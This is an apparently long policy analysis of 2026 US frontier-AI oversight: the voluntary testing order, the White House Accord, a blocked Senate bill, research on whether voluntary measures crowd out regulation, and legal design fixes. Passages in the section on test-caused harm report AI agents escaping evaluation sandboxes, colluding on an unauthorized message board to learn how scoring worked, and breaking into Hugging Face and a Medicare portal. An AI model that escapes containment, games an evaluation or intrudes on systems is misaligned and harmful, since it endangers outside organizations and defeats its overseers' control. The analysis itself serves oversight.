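Like Britain, the United States tests frontier models but cannot legally require developers to provide them. In June 2026 President Trump invited American developers to show the government their most capable models before release. In September he and the heads of six companies signed a voluntary agreement on outside audits, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). On the day of the signing, a senator blocked a bill that would have forced developers to give the government early access, so the timing, at least, suggests that voluntary measures crowded out a mandatory one.

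### What Executive Order 14409 set up

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. Much of the official text, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is about defending computer networks. It gave agencies 30 days to start strengthening federal systems and to form a clearinghouse that would find software flaws and coordinate repairs. The section on frontier models works as follows:

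1. The Departments of the Treasury, War (formerly Defense) and Homeland Security had 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities," which include hacking.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign communications and protects the government's own, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model."
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on qualifies.
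4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners."
5. The developer and the government can choose those partners together, so that organizations such as hospitals and banks can use the model to find and fix their own weaknesses.

The last step explains much of the design, because a model that is good at finding flaws helps both attackers and defenders, and early access gives defenders a head start. The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, so the public may have to wait longer.

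An unsigned earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. A month would still cover the time the European code suggests for most evaluations, but METR's review of Anthropic's research took much longer. "Up to 30 days" also allows a developer to offer a week.

Trump's order improves on Biden's Executive Order 14110 in one respect. It selects models by what they can do, so a small but dangerous model could qualify, whereas Biden's order initially selected them mainly by the computation used to train them. But officials have to test a model to find out whether it qualifies, and the developer decides whether to submit it, while Biden's order made reporting compulsory.

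Trump also specified that nothing in the order's section on frontier models authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement." The administration explains in the opening section that it refuses to hold back the industry with "overly burdensome regulation."

Besides providing for testing, the order told the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, including those who use AI agents to take data unlawfully. These are existing crimes that generally require intent, so they are a poor fit for an agent that breaks into a system when nobody asked it to.

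### Whether the framework is licensing in practice

The agencies finalized the voluntary framework in August but did not publish it. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the classified benchmark with the EU AI Act, whose criteria for sorting AI by risk are public.

Publishing the questions in a hacking test could help attackers and let developers train their models to do well on it. These are good reasons to keep the test secret, but they apply less to the terms on which companies take part, such as how much time the government gets and what happens if it finds something alarming. Wang and colleagues could check whether companies had kept their 2023 promises because the White House had published them, but nobody outside can do the same for this framework.

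Some lawyers doubt that the arrangement is as voluntary as it sounds. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) has the subtitle "A Voluntary Framework with Mandatory Implications." Those who argue that the framework amounts to licensing point to what a developer risks by staying out. The government asking for early access is also a large AI customer and helps choose which organizations get a model first. If a company refused the review and criminals then used its model in a major attack, the refusal would look very bad in court and in Congress. A company preparing to sell shares would also have to explain a refusal to investors.

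This is a reasonable account of why companies might take part, but the framework is not a licensing system, because the order does not let the agencies block a release. A developer can go ahead after the 30 days whatever the agencies have found. Officials might still persuade a company to wait, and the public would probably never hear about it. The government would then be exercising some of a licensing authority's power without published criteria or a way to appeal, which should worry companies as well as critics of the industry.

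### What a test of hacking ability misses

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that coverage depends only on a model's cyber abilities. A model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered, although Biden's order, the European code and the leading companies' frameworks all cover biological weapons.

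The gap may be smaller in practice, because general-purpose models tend to improve at many things at once. The best model at hacking will often be among the best at biology too, though models built specifically for biology are an exception. Government testers could also use their 30 days to look for other dangers, which the order neither requires nor forbids.

A larger problem is that a benchmark of hacking ability measures whether a model can break into a system, but not whether it will do so without being told to. GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved, fell short because of its behavior, and a model could have the same fault whatever its hacking score.

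The benchmark also leaves out harms unrelated to security, such as biased hiring software or dangerous medical advice. This omission is expected in an order about cybersecurity, and it doesn't show that the test made officials stop caring about other risks. But because this is the main federal program for examining models before release, a company could easily present a government review as broader than it was.

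### The four layers of the Accord

By September, company executives were warning about the pace of AI development and asking for regulation. Trump invited several of them to lunch at the White House on September 29. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), he afterward published a two-page agreement on his social network, Truth Social. Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the document, titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities."

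webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency ANI, quotes much of the text. Each company is to have four layers of "controls and audits":

1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and use. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and are meant to stop models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
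2. An internal team that checks whether the controls are working and makes sure that someone fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" that makes its own assessment of whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the other three layers and sees that problems are fixed.

As written, this goes further than the companies' 2023 promises. Unlike the June benchmark, the Accord also covers model behavior, biological threats and chemical threats.

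The main weakness of the Accord's audits is that the auditor checks whether a company's controls are "operating as intended," and the company decides what it intends. If a company built a filter to block 60% of requests for help with a chemical weapon, an auditor who found that it blocked 60% would have to report that it was working. California's SB 53 has a similar weakness.

The signatories also did not define "independent," although New York City had done so in its rules on bias audits. Under the Accord, a company could apparently hire a consulting firm that depends on it for other work. A strict definition, however, might exclude even METR, which had free use of Anthropic's models during its review.

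The auditor's findings go to the board, and the companies did not promise to publish them or send them to the government. A board can dismiss a chief executive, so Bovens's final stage, consequences, is partly present. But directors answer to shareholders, who may profit from an early release. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes and can replace the directors who are supposed to oversee him.

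Breaking the agreement also carries no penalty. Trump told reporters it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves, according to Mascellino. Asked why the public should trust them, he said, "Because they're outstanding people" (Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026)). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A company that broke a public promise might face claims that it had deceived customers or investors, but the agreement's wording is so general that a breach would be hard to prove.

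*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the White House announced on December 3 that the six companies had agreed to form their internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. They could fix the worst flaw in the Accord by giving auditors something to check besides a company's own intentions. But the companies must choose their auditors a month before the standards are due, and qualified evaluators are scarce, as the Frontier Model Forum has warned.

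### The bill that Cruz blocked

On the day of the White House lunch, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if a single senator objects. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, objected.

The table compares Warner's bill with the two voluntary arrangements.

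| | Executive Order 14409 | Accord | Warner's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal duty on developers | None | None | Yes |
| Government access to new models | Up to 30 days before trusted partners | None | At least 45 days before release |
| Who sets the standard | Security agencies, in secret | The companies, with minimum standards due in January | A new AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department |
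| Incident reports to the government | None | None | Within 30 days, or 72 hours for an imminent threat to national security |

Warner's bill also relied on testing, so a government that chose the Accord over the bill would have been choosing a weaker version of the same technique. In other cases, by contrast, critics say testing replaced impact assessment or liability. The bill and the Accord differ mainly in legal force, but also in incident reporting, which neither voluntary arrangement includes.

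Cruz objected partly because he thought the bill would give the new board and the Commerce Department too much authority, Roll Call reported. He wanted a role for "independent judges," and he wanted any federal standard to deal with the "patchwork" of state AI laws, as the preemption drafts would. He also described AI as a race with China and said Congress should not legislate hastily or without involving both parties.

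Cruz's reported reasons did not include the Accord or the June framework. He said he shared the safety concerns and was still working on his own catastrophic risk bill with Majority Leader John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. He may have had other reasons, but the ones he stated match positions he had held for at least two years.

Warner had cut his bill down to improve its chances. On the Senate floor he said that if Congress didn't get safety right, it might miss other subjects it also had to deal with, including national security and liability for AI agents. Warner, whose bill would make testing compulsory, was putting liability second. That order could delay liability rules, but he did not suggest that testing would make them unnecessary. In an op-ed published the same day, Republican Josh Hawley called for compulsory testing before release and said he would also introduce a bill on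 AI companies' liability.

### What had already stalled

The Senate talks were in trouble before anyone signed the Accord. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, reported on September 11 that senators disagreed about how far a law should go. Some House Democrats were asking Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the coming recess until Congress passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own AI bill. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported the same day that the executives' warnings had met "political intransigence" in Washington.

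At 4:43 a.m. on September 29, Semafor reported that the talks were at a standstill. Cruz and Klobuchar both said the committee would not act before the November election. Cruz told Everett and Gold that he was frustrated and that the committee could take up the bill only in the lame-duck session, the weeks after an election when the old Congress still sits. Warner's request also seems to have come before the White House released the text of the Accord, though senators knew about the meeting and may have known what was in the document.

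The next day, Cruz blocked a bill that would have let people sue over AI deepfakes, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). Its sponsor was Marsha Blackburn, a fellow Republican who had long disagreed with him about AI regulation. The Accord offers no substitute for such lawsuits, which suggests that Cruz was willing to stop AI bills whether or not there was a voluntary alternative.

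Speaker Johnson's remarks are better evidence for crowding-out. Outside the White House, he resisted calls for regulation and did not commit the House to any legislation. Johnson, who controls which bills reach the House floor, instead answered a question about law by pointing to audits under the industry's "statement of principles," with its "robust internal controls and layers of internal and external review." Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

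But the administration had rejected "overly burdensome regulation" in its June order, nearly four months before the companies promised any audits. The Accord gave opponents of regulation an example to cite and perhaps made their position easier to defend to a worried public, but there is little sign that it changed anyone's mind.

### When the tests themselves caused harm

Some of the incidents that caused alarm in September began as tests. To find out whether a model can hack, testers give it tools and targets, usually in an environment that is supposed to be sealed off from real systems. A capable model may get out if the barrier is weak.

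In July 2026, agents in a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face. METR found in its August investigation that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. Anthropic has also reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organizations' systems without permission, and Meta has disclosed a testing incident, according to Mascellino.

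These incidents are a problem for a policy built around testing before release, which depends on the public being safe while officials gather evidence. At Hugging Face, the harm came before release. An incident can also happen long before a developer is ready to show its model to the government, so 30 or 45 days of early access might come too late.

Incident reporting would have helped more. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program, but the Australian government did not hear about it until September (Information Age, 2026, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*). Warner's bill would have required a report within 30 days, although to an American board. OpenAI has since become more open. By mid-October it had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving (Fortune, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI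 incidents*), but it can stop publishing them at any time.

The testing failures also led to some new, though voluntary, promises of other checks. The Accord's wording on models that hack in unintended ways came after these disclosures and makes such behavior a matter for an outside auditor and the board.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On November 16, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, which the company had called a "warning shot." The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*.

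The suit shows that liability was still in use after the federal government had adopted both voluntary testing and audits. Neither the order nor the Accord gives companies a safe harbor or overrides state law. California could sue without new legislation from Congress or an auditor's report.

Records of OpenAI's tests may well help the state show that the attack was foreseeable. OpenAI has said that most of the cases it published dated from May or June, before the attack. The company could reply that using such records against it would discourage others from testing. No court has decided the case yet, so it is evidence that the mechanism is available, but not that it works.

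### Did the Accord cost the country a law?

Warner's bill is a weak example of a measure that voluntary testing and audits might have displaced. It did not yet have a number when he brought it to the floor, and a single objection stopped it. The talks among Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were more serious, because Thune, as majority leader, and Cruz, as committee chair, could have brought a bill to a vote. Mandatory oversight of frontier models was therefore a real option in September, but it was not close to becoming law.

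The evidence about motives is mixed. Johnson used the promised audits to deflect a question about legislation, and Trump preferred self-policing to new rules. But Cruz, who blocked the bill, relied on other arguments. Unlike Johnson, Senator Thom Tillis, another Republican, treated the meeting as a way of "getting the process started," in which rules that companies imposed on themselves would lead to some form of certification.

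Even without the Accord, a law would very probably have failed in September 2026. The talks had broken down over the content of the bill, and Trump could have vetoed anything that passed. That month is an imperfect comparison because the voluntary framework from June was already in place. But Hawley and Blumenthal had introduced a bill for compulsory evaluations in September 2025, before either arrangement existed, and Congress did not pass that bill either.

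The Accord's influence may come later. Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, reported that Warner would keep pushing the bill and that some senators wanted to return to the subject after the election. The companies wrote that "it may make sense to codify" their four layers eventually. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) suggests that the June framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight. By the time Congress returns to the subject, the companies will probably have auditors and perhaps minimum standards. Legislators could then make those standards compulsory, which would be much less work than starting from nothing, or cite them as proof that no law is needed.

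## Evidence from experiments and other industries

It is hard to tell from a single decision in Congress whether a promised audit made legislators less willing to pass a law, because many other things could have affected the decision. Researchers have looked for broader evidence by counting the AI rules that governments adopt. Others have run experiments, mostly on environmental policy, to see whether a mild measure weakens support for a stronger one. The chemical industry and employment law also provide decades of experience with companies that check themselves.

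### Counting rules in twenty jurisdictions

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, from August 2026, covers the European Union and 19 other jurisdictions, none of which hosts a frontier developer. Its researchers found 382 provisions on general-purpose AI in 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills. Of these, 136 concern evaluation, which here includes audits and certification. Another 183 prohibit something or require monitoring, roughly 60 concern risk assessment, and only 27 concern reporting serious incidents. (Some provisions belong to more than one group.)

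Of the 382 provisions, 85 (22%) are in binding law, and the EU and Brazil account for more than half of those. Only six of the 136 evaluation provisions (4%) are binding, compared with 79 of the other 246 (32%). Only two of the six require a model's developer to evaluate it, one in the EU's AI Act and the other in a South Korean law. Governments seem willing to recommend tests, but their binding rules more often prohibit particular uses of AI.

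The evaluation provisions are also undemanding. Ninety provide for self-assessment, while 30 allow an independent assessor. Most specify a kind of test but not what result would count as a failure. Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on its findings.

Incident reporting rules are weaker. Ten of the 20 jurisdictions have no reporting duty of their own, and 19 of the 27 provisions state no consequence for failing to report. Only three set both a deadline and a consequence.

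Jurisdictions with evaluation provisions are more likely to have incident reporting provisions too, the opposite of what we would expect if evaluation usually drove out reporting. Of the 16 with evaluation provisions, ten also have a reporting duty of their own. The four without them (Peru, South Africa, Switzerland and Taiwan) have nothing on reporting either. Overall, though, the provisions do look like the imbalance that critics of testing describe, with many on evaluation and few on what happens after an accident.

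That comparison doesn't rule out crowding-out by evaluation, because some governments are more active on AI and write more rules of every kind. To test for crowding-out, we would need to know what a government would have done without evaluation, and we can't learn that by counting existing rules. Canada, for example, has an evaluation institute but no duty to report serious AI incidents. Officials there may have thought the institute made such a duty unnecessary, or they may never have wanted one. One expert the researchers interviewed did not expect Canada to adopt a general AI law and attributed this to the government's priority on commercializing the technology, a reason unrelated to evaluation.

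The mapping also leaves out liability, so it could not show a loss of liability. Some of the 297 non-binding provisions may have more practical force than their legal form suggests. A Japanese interviewee said that organizations there take a ministry's guidance to mean "obey."

### What Congress has passed

The Emerging Technology Observatory, a research group at Georgetown University, runs the AGORA database of AI laws. Its *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* classifies 147 AI-related enactments from January 2020 to March 2025, most of them from annual defense acts. The most common strategies were government studies, support for research or training, evaluations, meetings of interested parties, and instructions to write further rules or guidance. Performance requirements and new institutions were rare. About twice as many enactments dealt with risks, such as poor security or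 reliability, as with actual harms.

Evaluation is popular in this count and binding requirements are scarce, but most of the evaluation is not frontier-model testing. The two most common types are conformity assessments, which check whether a system meets its specifications, and impact assessments. The figures therefore fit the critics' account less well than they seem to on a quick reading. They could also be read as evidence against Brian Chen's claim that red teaming had sidelined mechanisms such as impact assessment.

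They don't refute him either. In one of ETO's examples of an impact assessment, Congress told the Coast Guard to report on how uncrewed vessels affect its missions. Such a report is useful to the Coast Guard, but it has little in common with a study of how benefits software treats applicants. The count also includes only measures that passed, so it can't show which stronger proposals Congress rejected, or why.

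### Voluntary programs and support for regulation

Experiments are better for testing cause, because researchers can vary what people hear about a mild measure and keep everything else the same. Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, set out two competing hypotheses about how public support for a law changes after companies adopt a practice such as selling cage-free eggs. Support may fall because people decide that companies are already dealing with the problem, or it may rise, perhaps because the companies have shown that the practice is affordable.

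Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested whether voluntary programs reduce demand for environmental regulation among voters, activists and government officials. The activists included 2,374 supporters of the Audubon Society, a bird conservation group, and a separate sample of people who had signed a climate petition.

The questions, which appear in *Supporting Information for Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2018), covered six issues. The one on cars went as follows:

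1. The baseline question asked whether the government should require every new car to get at least 60 miles per gallon by 2020.
2. The next version asked people to suppose that all carmakers had voluntarily promised at least 50 miles per gallon, or in a weaker version 40.
3. In the last version, only half of the carmakers had made the promise.

The weaker promise was small, because federal rules already required cars and light trucks together to average 38 or 39 miles per gallon by 2020.

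Malhotra and colleagues found that relatively modest promises made all three groups less likely to want the stricter government rule. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part. In a Swiss survey experiment on how companies behave abroad, Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer (2021) likewise found that voluntary initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulation.

People who change their minds in this way aren't necessarily making a mistake. In a question about banning wind turbines where birds are at risk, the companies' stronger promise would reduce bird deaths by 60%. A ban would then save only 40% as many birds as before while giving up roughly the same amount of wind power, and a reasonable person might no longer think it worthwhile. The same change of mind is harder to justify for genetically modified food, because companies promised only to label it, which lets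 people avoid the food but doesn't make it any safer.

An AI evaluation is more like the label, because it doesn't reduce the danger until someone acts on the result. So dropping a liability bill because a company has promised to run tests is harder to defend than dropping the turbine ban.

These results apply to AI policy partly because government officials reacted much as voters did. The finding about participation is also relevant because six large companies signed the White House Accord, enough to look like most of the American industry, although Amazon and the leading Chinese developers did not. However, respondents had to assume that companies would keep their promises. An official who knows how little evidence companies published of keeping their 2023 promises might be less easily satisfied. Real officials also hear from lobbyists and party leaders, whose influence could easily outweigh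 an effect found in a survey.

### A green nudge and a carbon tax

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Fordham universities looked for the same effect in six experiments published in 2019. The milder measure was a nudge, which steers people toward a choice without removing the alternatives. Electricity suppliers would enroll customers in a renewable energy plan unless the customers opted out. The stronger measure was a carbon tax of $40 a ton.

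In the first three rows with results below and the two rows on different kinds of nudge, some participants could adopt only the tax, while others could adopt the tax, the nudge, both or neither. In the last three rows, everyone decided on both policies, but some considered the tax first and others the nudge.

| Comparison | Participants | Support for tax alone or first | Support for tax with nudge or after it |
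|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 201 | 70% | 55% |
| Repeat of the first | 401 | 72% | 63% |
| Repeat stressing the tax's cost | 399 | 46% | 38% |
| Green energy nudge | 402 | 45% | 26% |
| Retirement savings nudge | 400 | 44% | 44% |
| Order of questions varied | 409 | 61% | 43% |
| Public policy graduates | 321 | 76% | 59% |
| Final experiment | 379 | 70% | 60% |

The green energy nudge lowered support for the tax by 8 to 19 percentage points. Three of these differences (both repeats and the final experiment) were not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. When the researchers combined all the environmental comparisons, they found a clear effect of 0.30 standard deviations, which is fairly small by the conventions of psychology.

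The retirement savings result rules out a simpler explanation, that people just dislike adopting two policies at once, because the nudge reduced support for the tax only when both addressed the same problem. People who considered the tax first were no less willing to adopt the nudge afterward.

The researchers also found crowding-out among people with policy experience. The graduates came from a public policy school, and more than half of those who took part in that experiment had held a job in which they influenced policy. However, only 641 of the 4,455 graduates contacted completed the survey, so the sample may not represent policymakers in general.

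In the final experiment, the researchers found two ways to remove the effect. Among people who considered the nudge first, 60% supported the carbon tax. Support rose to 72% when the researchers also told people that the nudge would reduce total emissions only slightly, and to 73% when they explained that revenue from the tax could pay for cuts in other taxes. Neither message significantly changed support for the nudge. People could support both measures as long as they had an accurate idea of what the nudge would achieve.

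This is encouraging for AI policy, where a regulator could easily describe a test's limits. But even people who knew that the tax would do more than the nudge were less willing to adopt the tax once the nudge was available. They may have wanted a way to avoid the cost of the tax. Legislators who want to avoid a fight over liability have a similar motive, and some of them already understand what a red team can't find.

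Tests sometimes produce alarming news, which nudges do not, and this makes crowding-out less likely for AI. When AI agents broke out of an evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, the testing gave people a reason to want stronger rules. None of these experiments included a mild measure that could uncover new evidence of the problem.

The experiments also did not cover AI. A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could have half of a sample of legislative staff read about the White House Accord, then ask everyone about mandatory audits, incident reporting and liability. Another group could read that the auditors' findings go to each company's board and that the companies have not promised to publish them. If support for the stronger measures fell in the first group but not in the second, a plain description of the audits would be enough to prevent the effect.

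### Self-regulation in the chemical industry

Surveys can't show what companies do once they start to regulate themselves. Governments have tried voluntary environmental programs for decades, partly because these programs let companies choose cost-effective measures (Coglianese and Nash, *Motivating Without Mandates*). Critics say that such programs perform badly and that they discourage mandatory rules. These criticisms are separate, since a program could have either fault without the other, and *Voluntary Regulation* (Inaraja Vera, 2025) discusses them under different headings.

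The best-known study of performance concerns Responsible Care, a program the American chemical industry adopted after a 1984 gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members of the industry's main trade association had to commit to codes on pollution, safety and communication with their neighbors. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox used federal data on toxic releases to compare members with other chemical companies.

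Members reduced their pollution more slowly than nonmembers, and companies that polluted heavily compared with others in their part of the industry were more likely to join. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions. A careless company can benefit from the program's reputation while leaving the work to others, and if nobody punishes it, careful members have less reason to make an effort.

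Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later estimated that participation raised toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the program, but reduced accidents by roughly 70%. A plausible reason for the difference is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its own workers, while most of the harm from pollution falls on other people.

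If the same is true of AI companies, voluntary promises should work best where a company would suffer from its own failure, such as the theft of its model weights. We would expect less from promises about biased decisions or harm to strangers. (The companies' poor scores for documenting how they protect their weights do not contradict this, since security is something a company has good reasons not to describe in public.)

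The research on Responsible Care is much stronger evidence of bad performance than of crowding-out. King and Lenox did not test whether Congress passed fewer laws because of the program. Congress tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, about two years after the American program began, and added requirements to prevent chemical accidents. The program clearly did not prevent legislation, though Congress might have gone further without it.

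### When regulators relax

The field evidence of crowding-out is better for enforcement. More than 1,200 companies joined the US Environmental Protection Agency's 33/50 program, promising to cut emissions of 17 toxic pollutants by more than the law required. Innes and Sam (2008) found evidence that regulators then scrutinized these companies less, that companies joined partly because they expected this, and that pollution fell.

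One check weakened because companies had adopted another, but the public seems to have gained. An agency has a limited number of inspectors, so if companies that adopt voluntary checks pollute less, it can reasonably send its inspectors elsewhere.

This works only if volunteering is a reliable sign of good behavior. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied when it is. The agency had a policy of reducing penalties for companies that looked for, reported and fixed their own violations. Using data from 1993 to 2003 on industrial sites covered by the Clean Air Act, Short and Toffel examined which sites followed through after promising to police themselves.

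Sites were more likely to keep their promise to self-regulate when regulators were closely watching them and their competitors, and when they had made the promise without an explicit threat of sanctions. Sites with a poor record of obeying the law were less likely to keep it. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace ordinary enforcement.

The finding about threats slightly weakens the case for forcing AI companies to make promises, because a company that commits only to escape a penalty may do just enough to escape it. But the finding doesn't support leaving companies alone, because close surveillance of the whole industry had the opposite effect from threats.

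Toffel and Short (2011) found that regulators shifted enforcement away from companies that reported their own violations, and that these companies' compliance improved. The regulators' trust was apparently justified, at least on average.

AI regulators are less able to extend this kind of trust. Environmental inspectors have legal limits to enforce, equipment for measuring emissions, and years of records on thousands of sites. The EU's AI Office has only a small evaluation unit, and the US government has no comparable power to inspect frontier developers. These developers are also few, and their short records consist largely of what they chose to disclose. Without compulsory incident reports, a regulator can't easily tell whether a company has few accidents or just doesn't disclose them.

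### Audits as rituals

The British accounting professor Michael Power described how a check can lose its substance while everyone keeps performing it. In *The Audit Society* (1997), he examined how auditing in Britain spread in the 1980s and 1990s from company accounts to hospitals, universities and elsewhere.

He argues that an outside auditor can't watch every operation in a hospital or judge every lecture in a university, so the auditor looks at the organization's own system for checking quality. This gives the organization a reason to produce records that are easy to inspect. Staff spend time on those records, and some begin to aim for whatever the records measure. The audit report reassures people who can't judge the work themselves. If something later goes badly wrong, they tend to ask for more or better auditing and seldom ask whether an audit was the right tool.

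This closely fits the White House Accord, because most of its four layers consist of people checking other people's checks. The parallel is not exact, because the Accord does not rule out the auditor testing a model directly if the company allows it.

Power interpreted British institutions but didn't measure how often audits become rituals. Checking a system of controls can also be worthwhile. If a company claims to log everything its AI agents do, an auditor can find that half of the logs are missing without anyone reading them all.

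Financial auditors also work under detailed standards, and investors or a bankrupt client's creditors can sometimes sue them for careless work. AI auditors have no agreed standards yet, and the Accord gives no outsider a right to sue them. So for now, AI audits could be more prone to the problem than the financial audits that Power's account started with.

### Courts that accept a policy as proof

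Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law at the University of California, Berkeley, studied a form of crowding-out that requires no new legislation at all. Her main example in *Working Law* (2016) was employment discrimination, and the process she described has several stages:

1. Congress bans discrimination but says little about what an employer must do to comply.
2. Employers respond with visible measures such as written policies, complaint procedures and special offices.
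3. Personnel managers and lawyers come to regard these measures as what compliance means.
4. Judges adopt the same view, and treat a good policy as evidence that the employer did not discriminate, without asking whether the policy works.

Edelman called this legal endogeneity, because the organizations a law regulates help decide what it means. She and several colleagues tested the idea in *When Organizations Rule* (2011) by analyzing 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. They found that judges increasingly deferred to employers' policies and procedures.

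The Supreme Court made part of this explicit in 1998. In some cases of harassment by a supervisor, an employer can defend itself by showing that it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and that the employee unreasonably failed to use the available procedures. A complaint procedure can therefore defeat a claim even though Congress never changed the law, whereas the protection in the medical device cases came from a statute.

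The evidence is limited because the opinions leave out cases that settled. Federal courts also changed in other ways between 1965 and 1999, including which judges sat on them and what kinds of claims they heard, so it is hard to know how much of the growing deference was due to employers' policies becoming common. A written policy can also hurt a company if a plaintiff shows that the company ignored its own rules.

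Still, the early stages of this process are already visible in AI. Negligence law requires reasonable care but doesn't define it for frontier models. Developers have responded with safety frameworks, red teams and now outside auditors, and California's legislators built SB 53 around the frameworks. A judge deciding whether a developer took reasonable care might well start by asking whether it had a framework and followed it.

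A judge could reasonably start with the developer's safety framework, but may stop there without asking whether it covered the danger that caused the harm. California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, addressed this risk better than most because it would have told courts not to treat a developer's safety protocol as conclusive.

If Edelman's process takes hold in AI, the evidence would be in court opinions, once there are enough to compare, rather than in veto messages or floor speeches. California's suit against OpenAI may produce one of the first relevant opinions.

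## How regulators can keep one test from standing in for the rest

California's vetoed SB 1047 would have kept courts from treating a developer's safety protocol as conclusive. Legislators have several other ways to require a test without letting it replace other accountability mechanisms, and some take only a sentence of statute. Each prevents one way a test can displace those mechanisms, and each has a drawback.

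### Preserving other legal duties

A savings clause leaves other law intact when a new law takes effect. It guards against legal substitution, in which passing a test ends claims that people could otherwise bring. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has a broad savings clause. The Act's duties are "cumulative with any other duties or obligations imposed under other law" and do not limit existing rights or remedies, so a developer that meets every requirement can still face a negligence claim.

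Under U.S. federal car safety law, meeting a standard does not exempt anyone from liability "at common law," which means judge-made law. The equivalent clause for car bumpers, 49 USC 32506, refers to "liability provided by law," which includes claims under statutes. An AI law should use the broader wording, because discrimination claims mostly rest on statutes.

Even then, a savings clause can fail. The Supreme Court barred the airbag claim in *Geier v. American Honda* even though the car safety law contained one. According to the opinion, regulators had wanted carmakers to introduce a mix of safety devices gradually, and a duty to install airbags would have obstructed that plan. The court indicated that the clause would protect claims where a regulation only set a minimum. In 2011 it allowed a suit over a missing shoulder belt, although the same regulation gave carmakers a choice of belts,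 because preserving that choice was not one of the regulation's important aims. Congress could avoid this problem in AI law by stating that a required test is a minimum and that courts may expect more.

With a savings clause, companies get no legal certainty in return for testing, so they have less reason to support the law. A state's savings clause also can't stop Congress from overriding state law.

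### Counting a pass as evidence

A savings clause keeps a lawsuit possible but does not specify how much weight a court should give a passed test. Edelman's research on employment cases suggests that judges may come to give it too much. Under the *AI LEAD Act*, a 2025 bill from U.S. senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, a court "may consider" that an AI product met a safety regulation but could still find the product defective. If the product violated the regulation, the court would have to treat it as defective with respect to the risks the regulation addressed.

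The Drug and Device Law Blog (2025), written by lawyers who defend manufacturers, calls this arrangement biased. It notes that the European Union's new product liability law only presumes a defect in such cases, so the company can rebut it. The objection has some merit for AI, where a regulation may mostly concern paperwork. But the bill's wording closely follows the American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of product liability law, so it would treat AI much like other products.

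The bill also counts testing and auditing as part of a product's design. An injured person could therefore argue that the developer tested carelessly, which gives developers a reason to test well. The drawback of the whole approach is that a developer whose product passes every test still can't predict what a jury will decide.

### Stating what a test assumes

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, propose that developers publish the assumptions behind their evaluations, justify them, and submit both to outside experts. They list three assumptions about existing models:

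- The testers have considered every relevant way the model could do harm.
- A model that fails the practice task could not do the real, dangerous one.
- The testers have drawn out the model's full abilities.

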